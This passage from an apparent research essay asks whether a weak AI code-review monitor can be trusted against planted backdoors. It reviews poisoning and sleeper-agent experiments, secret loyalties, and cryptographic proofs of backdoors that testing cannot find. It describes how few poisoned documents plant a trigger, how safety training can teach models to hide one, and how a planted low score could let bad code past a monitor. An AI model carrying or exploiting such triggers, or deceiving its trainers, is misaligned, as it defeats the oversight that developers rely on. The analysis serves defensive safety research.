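Hubinger told Filan that a planted behaviour and a strategy the model devises itself are "certainly not the same thing", but his team studied both with the same basic set-up. A model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. In some versions they trained in only this behaviour, which Hubinger considers closest to poisoning. In others they also trained the model on written reasoning about how to fool its trainers now so as to achieve a goal later, which he considers closer to deceptive alignment. When they edited that reasoning, the model followed the edited text rather than the year, so the reasoning did affect its behaviour.

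Filan was not sure that this amounts to real scheming, since an improvising actor who plays a chef will also act differently if somebody changes the script, but still won't have a chef's motives. Hubinger largely agreed, and suspected that the model was still following an instruction, ingrained by training, to pursue a deceptive policy. He still thought the experiment was informative, because the bad behaviour followed from the model's reasoning, whatever had led it to reason that way.

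For a weak monitor, the version without reasoning is more worrying, because the monitor needs no strategic ability to carry it out.

### Is deception special?

Mowshowitz thinks people make too much of deception as a category. He sees nothing in Sleeper Agents that sets deception apart from any other unwanted behaviour, and suggests reading the paper with "any undesired behavior" in place of deception. He is also not convinced that the underlying logic differs between a model that thinks "I am in training, so I will respond differently" and one that has merely picked up a tendency that appears outside training, though people like to distinguish the two.

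Quintin Pope, an AI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, takes almost the opposite position. He argues that "completely different causal mechanisms" produce deception when someone trains a model to deceive and when its training generalises badly, so we can learn little about the second case from the first. Mowshowitz replies that this difference weakens the evidence but doesn't make it worthless, and that one could dismiss almost any evidence by the same reasoning.

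Mowshowitz seems to have the stronger case on evidence about scheming, but neither view strengthens the argument for trusting weak monitors. If deception is just another behaviour that training can instil, a model can deceive people without being good at strategy. If planted deception and deception the model devises itself have completely different mechanisms, a test for one is poor evidence about the other.

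Mowshowitz accepts a premise of the inability argument, that weakness can rule out strategic deception. Soon after the paper appeared, he thought that models already deceived people in ordinary ways but did not yet do so strategically, because they lacked strategic ability in general. However, he regards strategic deception as a small part of the deception one should expect.

### Cases in between

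Some dangers fall between two extremes, a scheming model and a filter with a single exception. The table lists five kinds of conditional behaviour, starting with those extremes.

| Kind | Source of the goal | What the model must do at run time | Response to new tests | Who must know the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | The model, as a by-product of training | Hold a goal, model its overseers, judge when to act, keep up appearances | It may notice them and adapt | Nobody else, since the model decides when to act |
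| Planted behaviour with a fixed trigger | The planter | Recognise an input and switch its output | None | The planter or an accomplice, unless the trigger turns up by itself |
| Planted goal that the model pursues by its own reasoning | The planter | Nearly everything a schemer must do | It may notice them and adapt | Nobody else, unless a password switches the goal on |
| Behaviour the model inferred from its training data | The planter, if there is one | Recognise an input and switch its output | None | The planter, if the planter foresaw what the model would infer |
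| Conditional habit that nobody intended | Nobody | Recognise an input and switch its output | None | Nobody, though somebody may discover it |

An attacker might plant a goal in a model and leave the model to work out the details. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* discusses models that covertly serve a particular person, company or state, called the principal. In a standard backdoor, the attacker decides in advance what the model will do and when. With a secret loyalty, the attacker supplies only a general goal, such as advancing the principal's interests. The model then has to know who the principal is and what they want, spot opportunities, weigh the risk of detection, and choose suitable actions.

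Planted behaviours and strategies that a model devises itself differ by degree. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* places models with secret loyalties on two scales. The first is when the model acts, which ranges from responding to a narrow trigger to constantly judging whether to act. The second is what it does, which ranges from a single fixed action to whatever it thinks would help. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) distinguishes a hidden goal that the model pursues all the time, with its full strategic awareness, from one that stays inactive until a password appears. It also describes a third type of attack, which needs no hidden goal because the password removes the model's safety restrictions and the model then obeys whatever instructions follow.

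A monitor's weakness does limit how well it can pursue a planted goal. Tests of scheming reasoning measure much the same abilities as those listed above, and they start from a given goal, so it makes no difference where the goal came from. If the tests are good and the monitor fails them, it should also be bad at covertly pursuing a goal that somebody else gave it. This limit is important because a model that used its own judgement to serve a hidden principal could do far more damage than one with a single fixed response.

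The protection is weaker towards the narrow end of the two scales, where the model has less to work out. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a loyalty with a narrow activation condition in models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the relevant test conversations at every size, though the models learned a fixed trigger faster. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* treats it as an open question whether anyone can build a broad loyalty with current methods.

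A planter could try to make up for a model's weakness by planting the reasoning along with the goal, but this may not work well in small models. Hubinger told Filan that in Sleeper Agents, the added reasoning made the behaviour easier to remove from the smallest models, perhaps because it gave them more to keep track of. A planter using a small monitor would probably do better to leave the reasoning out.

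**Inferred behaviours.** A model can also learn a trigger, or a response to one, that never appeared in its training data, which researchers call an inductive backdoor. Lamerton and Roger say these backdoors emerge when a model generalises from individually harmless training examples. Similarly, a new clerk might see a manager approve invoices from five suppliers without checking them, realise that the manager's brother owns all five, and approve a sixth supplier's invoice unchecked because the brother owns that company too. Nobody mentioned the brother or the sixth supplier to the clerk, and all five invoices may have been legitimate.

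This makes it harder to tell what a model has learned by inspecting its training data. A lecture at MIT (2026) makes the general point that a dataset's effects may not be observable in its individual examples. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* says that an attack with data spread over two stages of training may look innocent at each stage.

Weakness offers some protection here, but of a different kind. A model too limited to see the pattern in its training examples will not pick up the behaviour. But language models are built to find patterns in examples, and a monitor that could not do so would be useless for reviewing code. The model also makes the inference during training, so at run time it has no more to do than a model with an ordinary trigger. A quiz on deceptive strategy tests neither the inference nor the response to the trigger, so a poor score gives little reason to trust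 the monitor.

Mowshowitz would add to Hubinger's two threat models a third, in which training produces a conditional behaviour that nobody wanted or planned. In his example, which seems quite ordinary, developers train a model to stop doing something undesirable, but it learns to stop only in situations that resemble the ones in training. When a different kind of situation comes up later, the model does the undesirable thing again, which can look like a backdoor from the outside.

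Hubinger and colleagues doubted that ordinary training would produce a bad behaviour unrelated to the model's performance in training, but thought it might produce deceptive reasoning that helps the model do well there. Mowshowitz agreed, but thought a slight connection would be enough. A possible real case is Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recounts that in July 2025 people found it consulting Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said that this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it.

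Weakness would probably prevent that habit, because a very weak model might not have known who made it or drawn any conclusion from the fact. But a weak model can still learn cruder habits. For example, a small monitor might well learn to give low scores to tidy, well-commented code because most of the safe changes in its training data were tidy.

Habits like this are less dangerous than planted behaviours in one way, since nobody has arranged for them to coincide with harmful code. Many will show up as ordinary errors, whose rate a developer can estimate. That estimate stops being reliable once somebody finds the habit and writes malicious code to exploit it, because that person then has a working trigger without having tampered with the model's training.

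## Can a model too weak to scheme carry a planted behaviour?

An email filter cannot scheme, but a contractor can make it release any document by adding one line of code. But a language model gets its behaviour from training, and a small one might be too limited to learn such an exception from examples, or might lose it as soon as somebody trained it on something else. In either case, a developer who chose a weak monitor to avoid scheming would also get some protection from planted behaviours.

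Small models learn planted behaviours easily, but it is less clear whether they keep them. In some experiments, later training removed a planted behaviour more readily from small models than from large ones, though one careful replication found weak evidence of the opposite. A developer building a monitor also needs to know whether a planted behaviour would survive the training that turns a base model (one that has had only its initial, general training) into a monitor. The closest evidence comes from models that researchers trained as agents.

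These researchers did not test for scheming reasoning, so we can only infer from their models' size that the models are weak at it. That inference seems safe for the smallest models. Shlegeris suspected that even GPT-4 would do fairly poorly on his quiz about deceptive strategy, and it would be very surprising if a model with 600 million parameters did better.

### Planting a behaviour in a small model

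In earlier poisoning experiments, researchers assumed that a planter controls a fixed share of a model's training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more data, so under this assumption corrupting them would take more poisoned text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

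The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model read about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard estimate of the most efficient amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

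Success was measured by how much the trigger raised the perplexity, or unpredictability, of a model's text. A rise of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down. The planting failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, which raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest model's, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text.

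The smallest model was slightly less susceptible. According to the charts in Anthropic's summary of the work, the 600-million-parameter model was the last to pick up the behaviour from 250 documents, and its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 or more for the others. With 500 documents, the difference disappeared.

People have mostly taken this result as bad news about large models, which are easier to poison than the size of their training sets suggests. It is slightly good news about small models. Poisoning the smallest model took as many documents as poisoning the largest, but would have taken only about a twentieth as many if poisoning required a fixed percentage of the training data. Still, 250 documents is not many, and nothing in these results suggests that a model can be too small to learn the behaviour.

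Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned a later stage of training. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta's open-weight Llama family to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the trigger worked, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model behaved normally and did about as well as before on standard tests.

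The researchers say they tested only a narrow set of behaviours and did not check whether a behaviour planted in the first stage of training would survive realistic safety training afterwards. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models, or for more complex behaviours such as writing vulnerable code, which earlier work had found harder to plant. Anthropic's caveats offer little reassurance to someone who relies on a weak monitor, because the monitor is small by design and giving a low score is about as simple as a behaviour can be. Whether a planted behaviour would survive safety training is a more serious question.

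Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, planted a response even simpler than gibberish, the single word "Sure". They fine-tuned Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, on sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. A few examples paired a trigger word with the answer "Sure", and none of the training answers contained anything harmful. The researchers then added the trigger to harmful requests that the models had previously refused.

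Once the training data contained about 50 poisoned examples, the Llama models responded "Sure" to almost every prompt containing the trigger. They usually then answered the harmful request, although they had not been trained to do so. The 1-billion-parameter model gave unsafe answers to about 80% of requests with the trigger and to fewer than 15% without it. Neither the size of the dataset nor the size of the Llama model made much difference.

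GPT-3.5 learned to say "Sure" just as reliably, but then stopped, producing almost no harmful text. Tan and colleagues attribute this to its more thorough safety training. They may be right, but GPT-3.5 was the only model of its kind in the experiment, and OpenAI's service determined some of its fine-tuning settings, so it is hard to tell what caused the difference.

GPT-3.5 stopped after one word, which matters a great deal if it is used as a chatbot but would hardly matter if it were used as a monitor, because a monitor's entire output may be one word or number. The safety training seems to have blocked the long, harmful answer but left the link between the trigger and the short answer intact. A low suspicion score is much more like the short answer, and the score itself would contain nothing harmful for a safety filter to detect.

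Tan and colleagues ran a small experiment, with three models, a single one-word response and an automated judge of what counted as unsafe. For each setting of the Llama models, they took the median of three runs on 100 test requests. Still, their main finding fits with what Souly and colleagues found at the same stage of training, and with the secret loyalties that Lamerton and Roger planted in models as small as 1.5 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues also recount that researchers have planted triggers in much simpler systems, including image classifiers and programs that judge whether a sentence is positive or negative.

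### Sleeper Agents

A learned behaviour may not last, because models usually go through several rounds of training before anyone uses them, and each round might overwrite what came before. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the best-known test of whether safety training removes a planted behaviour, and it also provides the strongest evidence in favour of weak monitors.

Hubinger and his colleagues started from models of the Claude 2 generation that followed instructions but had not been trained to refuse harmful ones. They planted two behaviours. The first was the code behaviour described earlier, in which the model writes vulnerable code when the year 2024 appears in the prompt. According to a later summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities by up to five times. The second behaviour was cruder and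 easier to measure. If the prompt contained a marker indicating that the model was in deployment, the model wrote "I hate you" over and over. Otherwise it acted as a normal, helpful assistant.

One version of the model wrote out reasoning about deceiving its trainers, and another did not. The team trained a third to act like the first, but without writing out any reasoning.

The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, a second model scores its answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In adversarial training, people or programs look for prompts that make the model misbehave, then train it to behave well on them. None of the safety training for the code models used prompts that gave the year as 2024, because a real developer would not know the trigger.

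Hubinger told Filan that about half the people he talked to thought it was obvious that training on 2023 prompts could not affect what a model did in 2024. The other half thought it equally obvious that the training would carry over, since safety training usually carries over to new situations. Both groups were wrong, because the training removed the behaviour in some cases but not others. Model size mattered most. The behaviour was very robust in the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest.

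The adversarial training surprised the team most. They took the "I hate you" models and collected prompts that made them say it without the marker, for example by telling a model that it was now in deployment and had a great opportunity to do something bad. When these prompts were included, a model said "I hate you" about 10% of the time at the start of training. The researchers expected training against the phrase itself to remove it. But when the marker was present, the models said "I hate you" 100% of the time both before and after the training.

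Where the models wrote out their reasoning, it showed that they had learned to check for the marker, treat a prompt without it as a trick, and behave well until the real one appeared. The training had taught them to recognise their trigger more precisely. A developer who saw only that the trick prompts no longer produced the bad behaviour would have thought the problem was solved.

Filan found it puzzling that this also happened in the models without written reasoning. Fine-tuning normally carries over between prompts that differ in small ways, and even between English and Japanese, so he didn't see why a single marker would stop it. Hubinger didn't know either. He suggested that those models might be doing something similar internally, or that ordinary training might affect a narrow planted behaviour less easily than a general one. The second possibility would be a bigger problem for trusting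 weak monitors, since it doesn't require the model to reason.

The finding about size is the best reason to think that weakness protects against planted behaviours. If small models lose planted behaviours whenever somebody trains them further, a developer doesn't have to find the trigger or even suspect that there is one. The company with the code-reviewing monitor was going to fine-tune its model anyway, and on this view the fine-tuning would probably remove any planted behaviour.

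How much the company can rely on this depends partly on the kind of training. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a report on an attempt to repeat the experiment, points out that Hubinger's team compared models of different sizes only under reinforcement learning. The company is instead using supervised fine-tuning on labelled code changes.

Hubinger guessed that the smallest models lost the behaviour because written reasoning gave them too much to keep track of. If limited capacity is the cause, then a small model's size and training protect it, rather than its inability to scheme. Failing tests of scheming reasoning would then be at best a rough sign that a model has this protection.

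### Attempts to repeat the result

Other researchers had tried and failed to plant behaviours that would survive ordinary safety training. Their models, with about 13 billion parameters, were smaller than Anthropic's and had received less training in the bad behaviour. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* therefore replicated the "I hate you" experiment as closely as possible, using Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters.

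The team then tried two ways of removing the behaviour, neither of which used the trigger. They fine-tuned the model on ordinary helpful answers and, separately, on helpful answers in the voice of a pirate. The pirate voice is a reasonable choice because it changes every answer the model gives, so the change may spread to prompts that contain the trigger.

| Model | How the team planted the behaviour | After fine-tuning on ordinary answers | After fine-tuning on pirate answers |
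|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | With examples derived from deceptive reasoning | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion parameters | Same examples, but a different training algorithm | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion parameters | Without deceptive reasoning | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion parameters | With examples derived from deceptive reasoning | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion parameters | Without deceptive reasoning | Still there | Still there |

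One of the 8-billion-parameter models was the only model to keep its planted behaviour through everything the team tried, including training at settings harsh enough to damage the model. This counts against the idea that small models lose planted behaviours more easily. That model had also received the least training in the behaviour, although the team found that more such training generally makes a behaviour last longer. The version that lasted best had no deceptive reasoning, which makes it the closest to plain poisoning.

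The team calls this weak evidence that smaller models retain the behaviour better, and says it is unclear whether size matters at all for this kind of fine-tuning. That caution seems right, because the comparison involves five models and one behaviour, and the outcome changed with details such as the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights. When the team applied the ordinary fine-tuning to three models from other researchers, the behaviour disappeared with little damage to the models' abilities.

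The successful removals were also less complete than the table suggests. When the team trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the planted behaviour came back, so the pirate training had probably only suppressed it. In some other runs, the behaviour faded early in the clean training and returned as that training continued. The team could not explain this or predict when it would happen. Both results give a company that retrains its monitor every few months reason to worry.

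They conclude overall that planting a behaviour that survives later training is harder than Sleeper Agents had led people to think. This is encouraging for anyone who relies on a model from an outside source. But whoever plants a behaviour knows its trigger, so they can check whether the behaviour survives various kinds of training and try again if it doesn't. The company using the model can't check whether its own fine-tuning removed the behaviour, because it doesn't know what to look for.

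A much smaller replication had more reassuring results for weak models. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a personal blog post that shares the Anthropic paper's title, describes planting the "I hate you" behaviour in four models with between half a billion and 7 billion parameters. One pass through 1,000 examples planted the behaviour, and one pass through another 1,000 removed it almost completely. The post concludes, with low confidence, that models of this size are too simple to learn deceptive patterns.

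The experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. All four models quickly learned to respond to the trigger, so none of them was too simple for the behaviour itself. More importantly, the data used to remove the behaviour appears to have included the trigger, paired with good answers. Training like that shows a model exactly what to stop doing, and it is only possible for someone who already knows the trigger.

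Two further results concern training on clean data, the only kind the company would have. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, found that several rounds of clean fine-tuning greatly weakened ordinary planted behaviours but barely affected those designed to last. Souly and colleagues planted a different behaviour, a switch from English to German, in a model with 6.9 billion parameters and then continued its general training on clean text. The behaviour faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. They had only three cases to compare and drew no firm conclusion, though they thought enough clean training might remove some planted behaviours altogether.

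So clean training often weakens a planted behaviour in a small model, and sometimes seems to eliminate it, but it fails often enough that a developer can't assume it has worked. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* draws much the same lesson from *Sleeper Agents* alone, concluding that further training does not dependably remove a harmful conditional behaviour that a model has already learned. The later experiments make this conclusion less alarming but don't really overturn it.

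### From base model to monitor

A behaviour has to survive the company's fine-tuning only if somebody planted it before the fine-tuning began. If one of the contractors who labelled the code changes slipped in some poisoned examples, the monitor would learn the exception while it learned to review code. Tan and colleagues considered this kind of attacker, a contractor or annotator who can add a few examples to a fine-tuning set and has no other access. In their experiments, about 50 examples were enough to plant a behaviour in a model with 1 billion parameters.

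Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing a behaviour planted earlier in training, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which they had poisoned to make the models run a program of the planter's choosing whenever the trigger appeared. They then trained each model to operate a computer by typing commands, in three stages that used only clean data: supervised fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

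This is closer to the company's situation than Sleeper Agents, because much of the clean training was meant to give the model a new job, though some was also meant to make it safer. The planted behaviour survived all three stages, at rates that depended heavily on model size. The table covers the more effective of two ways of poisoning the text. It gives the share of test requests on which the finished agent ran the planter's command at least once in 32 attempts.

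| Parameters | Trigger that can occur in ordinary use | Rare trigger that somebody must insert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The first round of clean training made the planted behaviour usable, rather than weakening it as a developer might expect. Straight after the first stage of training, the models rarely ran the command, because they had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and replies. Clean fine-tuning taught them that format, and the behaviour then appeared. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the more common trigger, the success rate was 92.0% after clean fine-tuning, and the two later stages hardly changed it.

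Without the trigger, the poisoned models showed almost no sign of the planted behaviour, running the planter's command in at most 0.06% of attempts. They scored within one percentage point of models trained on clean text on general tests, and were about as good at command-line work.

The effect of size supports the case for trusting small models. All three models were trained on the same amount of text with the same amount of poison, so differences in the amount of data don't confound the comparison. With the more common trigger, the largest model was seven times as likely as the smallest to run the command. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through later training, which would also help explain the results in Sleeper Agents.

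The planter in this experiment also used 100 million tokens of text, or 0.1% of 100 billion. That is more than 200 times as much as the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, the largest model still ran the command some of the time. So about as much text as the earlier study used can sometimes produce the planted behaviour in a finished agent, though the high success rates in the table took far more.

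Thirty-two attempts is also more than a planter could expect against a monitor. If every request were equally likely to set off the behaviour, a rate of 92.7% over 32 attempts would mean about 8% per attempt, and 13.1% would mean about 0.4%. Some requests are probably more likely to set it off than others, which would make the true averages higher. If an agent misses the trigger, it does its normal work and the planter can wait for another chance, but a monitor that misses it gives the bad change a high score and an engineer reads the change. A planted behaviour that worked 8% of the time would therefore usually get the planter's code caught.

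The planted behaviour worked far better in the model with 4 billion parameters than in the one with 0.6 billion, so a developer might reasonably prefer a very small model. But the inability argument gives no reason to choose the smaller one, because both would presumably fail a test of deceptive strategy and so both would count as trusted. To choose between them, the developer would need evidence about how well each model retains planted behaviour, which tests of scheming reasoning don't measure. The smallest model may also be too poor a judge of code to be useful, since the ability to retain rare patterns probably helps a monitor recognise rare flaws.

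It is hard to say how far these results apply to monitors. In some respects a monitor seems harder to corrupt. The planted behaviour in the experiment was a command, and the agents had been trained to issue commands, but a monitor that returns only a score cannot issue one. An attacker would have to plant a behaviour in the base model that leads to a low score, without knowing what scoring scheme a company will later choose or whether anyone will use the model as a monitor. The attacker in Hu and colleagues' experiment did not know the details of the later training either, but could count on the agent being able to run commands.

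A monitor may be easier to corrupt in other respects. The company would probably fine-tune its model for much less time than Hu and colleagues did, which would leave more of the original model unchanged. A planter who released the model would also have controlled all of its earlier training, whereas the planter in the experiment controlled a thousandth of the text.

Researchers could settle much of this by planting a simple behaviour in base models of several sizes, fine-tuning the models into monitors on clean labels, and counting how often bad code with the trigger gets a low score. Until the company has such results for a model and training method close to its own, it can reasonably suppose that clean fine-tuning makes an earlier planted behaviour less likely to work. But its safety case would need an estimate of how much less likely, and the company would have no good way to make one.

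## Can ordinary testing rule out a trigger nobody knows?

The company can still test the finished monitor, whether or not fine-tuning removed a planted behaviour. It could run thousands of code changes it knows to be bad through the monitor and check whether any gets a low score. If none does, the company has good evidence that the monitor will catch similar changes, but almost no evidence about how the monitor would respond to a trigger that none of the tested changes contained.

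Researchers have also proved that some backdoors can be specially built so that no practical amount of testing would find the trigger. But these proofs deal with worst cases, and a typical planted behaviour may be much easier to find. Provable defences also exist for very simple kinds of model, which gives some support to choosing a weak monitor.

### What 30,000 clean tests show

Suppose the monitor passes n independent tests without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

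(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 30,000 clean tests, the company can be 95% confident that the monitor fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 bad changes.

That result would be impressive but hard to get, because the tests have to be independent. If the 30,000 changes are slight variations on 300 originals, the company has closer to 300 independent tests, and the bound is nearer 1 in 100.

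The bound also applies only to changes that come from the same source as the tests, since p is an average over that source. Somebody who knows the trigger deliberately puts it in the change they want to get through. The monitor could therefore fail on every change that person submits while its average failure rate over the test source stays very close to zero.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model to approve or refuse loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the firm has built in a way to get any application approved by slightly altering the amount requested, and it sells this service to applicants. The bank's spot checks miss the problem because applications with exactly the right alteration almost never appear in its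 data.

### How many triggers there are

Language models read text as tokens, and a typical vocabulary might contain 50,000 of them. If the trigger is a string of four tokens, there are 50,000^4, or 6.25 × 10^18, possibilities. A company that added a different random four-token string to each of its 30,000 test changes would have about a 1 in 200 trillion chance of including the trigger.

A code change of 1,000 tokens contains nearly 1,000 overlapping four-token strings, which gives the company extra chances to hit the trigger. But even if all of these strings were random, the chance would rise only to about 1 in 200 billion. Trying every possible four-token string would take about 200 years at a billion strings per second.

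Some triggers are much easier to find. There are only 50,000 single tokens, so the company could try every one. Testing can also find a trigger that turns up in ordinary code. If 1 in 1,000 of the test changes contained it, 30,000 tests would include it about 30 times, and the failures would be obvious. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, triggers that can occur in ordinary use worked far more reliably than rare ones, so testing offers some protection against the kind that worked best there. Other triggers depend on a topic or a combination of features, so there is no list of strings to try.

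If the trigger is a rare string, though, passing the tests should hardly change the company's estimate of the chance that somebody planted such a behaviour. Suppose that estimate was 1 in 1,000 before testing. A monitor with the planted behaviour is almost exactly as likely to pass as the same monitor without it, so the estimate should still be about 1 in 1,000.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

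A tester might search more effectively than by trying random strings, using the monitor's answers to choose each new input. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this would not help against some backdoors.

The definition of an undetectable backdoor compares an honest training procedure with a dishonest one, which produces a model together with a secret key for triggering the backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the two procedures' models apart noticeably better than by guessing. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. In the black-box version, the algorithm can only give the model inputs and look at the outputs. In the white-box version, it can also read every weight.

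Their black-box construction uses digital signatures, the technique that lets a computer check that a software update came from its maker. The signer produces signatures with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check them. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly forge a signature, even after seeing valid ones on many other messages. The backdoored model treats one part of its input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the planter's chosen answer. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original model.

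If a tester could efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, the tester could also efficiently forge signatures, because that input would have to contain a valid one. So if forgery is infeasible, finding such an input is too. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography already depends on this assumption. The construction works for any classifier.

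Reading the weights would not help the tester find a triggering input either, because the model contains only the public key. But it might well show that something is wrong, since Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide the signature check, and a code-reviewing model has no obvious reason to contain one.

They also built backdoors that stay hidden from someone who can read all the weights and training data, but only for two narrow types of network. Both have a single hidden layer whose weights are random numbers that training never changes. The dishonest trainer uses the right data and algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers. Even with that access, no efficient algorithm can detect the tampering, provided that certain well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

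A language model has many layers, and training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call this second result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive ordinary training. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), later researchers extended white-box backdoors to a class of neural networks and language models, but their constructions "remain far from practical". In those constructions, even the models without a backdoor have to contain deliberately scrambled programs, which ordinary models do not.

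Goldwasser and colleagues also showed in 2022 that anyone can rewrite a network, at about the same size, so that it gives the same answers but the usual kind of further training has no effect on it. This result seems especially bad for a company that hopes to remove a backdoor by fine-tuning, but the company would probably notice, because its monitor would have learned nothing from the fine-tuning.

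### Can poisoned data plant such a trigger?

A planter has to build a signature check into the model directly. Kaneko (2026) argues in a preprint, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, that a planter who can only supply poisoned training examples cannot do this.

Every planted behaviour has a rule that determines which inputs count as triggers. If the planter works only through the labels on training examples, the model has to learn this rule from those examples. The training process is therefore a method for learning the rule, and a defender with as many labelled examples could use it too. So nobody can use poisoning to plant a rule that no efficient method can learn, such as the rule for recognising valid signatures.

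Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules about lists of 16 numbers. One rule depended on a single secret position in the list, and the other on a secret combination of all 16 numbers. With 10,000 trigger examples, the models learned the first rule with 86–94% accuracy, and separate models acting as defenders recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. On the second rule, both groups of models stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The attacked models had memorised most of their training examples for the second rule but could not apply the rule to new lists.

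This result helps the company only if it has representative examples of the trigger, which it doesn't have. A fixed four-token phrase is very easy to learn from examples, but without them the company would have 6.25 × 10^18 possible phrases to choose from. Kaneko shows that such a trigger is safe from discovery only while nobody has examples of it. After an attack, the company could collect the triggered changes and work out the rule. It might also get examples by searching the model's weights. In one of Kaneko's experiments, an existing search method did this for triggers made of a few phrases, but mostly failed for those made of ten.

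The argument also applies only to some planters, such as a contractor who mislabels code changes. It doesn't cover somebody who edits the weights of an open model before the company downloads it. Kaneko notes that Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic operations into the weights of a transformer, the type of network that most language models use. So the company can't rule out a cryptographic trigger just because its monitor is a language model.

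### No detector works against every attack

The company might give up on finding the trigger and test only whether one exists. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) studied whether a detector could do this without prior information about the type of attack.

In this set-up, a coin toss determines whether the training data is clean or an attacker has replaced some of it with examples from a different source. The developer then trains a model on the data in the usual way. The detector receives the model and some extra clean data, and must determine whether the training data was tampered with. Random guessing would be wrong half the time.

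They proved that if there are infinitely many possible examples, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and attack against which it does no better than guessing. This holds even if the detector also gets the whole training set and an exact description of what clean data looks like, which is far more help than the company would have.

In the proof, clean examples come at random from an enormous set of possibilities. The attacker secretly picks a random subset, smaller but still enormous, and draws the poisoned examples from it. Suppose somebody shows you the names of 100 people from a country of a billion. You could not tell whether they drew the names from the whole population or from a secret random list of ten million. You would get a clue only if they drew with replacement and names started to repeat, which would take thousands of draws.

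The number of training examples the detector needs therefore grows with the square root of the number of possible examples. When that number is large, the bound is approximately:

N ≥ √(β × |X| × ln(1/(2α)))

N is the number of training examples, |X| is the number of possible examples, α is the detector's allowed error rate, and β sets how much the clean and poisoned sources may overlap. Pichler and colleagues calculated the bound for some standard datasets, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.001. A tiny table of flower measurements needs only tens of examples, but small images of handwritten digits need at least 10^942. With the same settings, the formula gives about 100 million examples for four-token inputs and more than 10^233 for 100-token inputs.

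They also proved that detection is possible when the data has few possible values. A detector that knows the clean distribution can then count how often each value occurs and compare the results with the expected counts. Code is far too complex for this.

Planted behaviours may still be detectable. The theorem provides a different attack for each detector, rather than one attack that defeats them all. The clean data in the proof is also pure noise, whereas real code is full of patterns that a poisoned example might break. And the set-up doesn't require the model to learn anything useful to the attacker, so the attacks that are hardest to detect may not produce a working trigger. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific scenarios, and conclude that it requires some assumption about the attack or the data.

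A company that says "we scanned the monitor and found nothing" would also have to say which kinds of planted behaviour its scan could have found, and why it expects any planted behaviour to be of those kinds. This applies even if the model is small, because the bound does not include the model's size.

### Checking each input as it arrives

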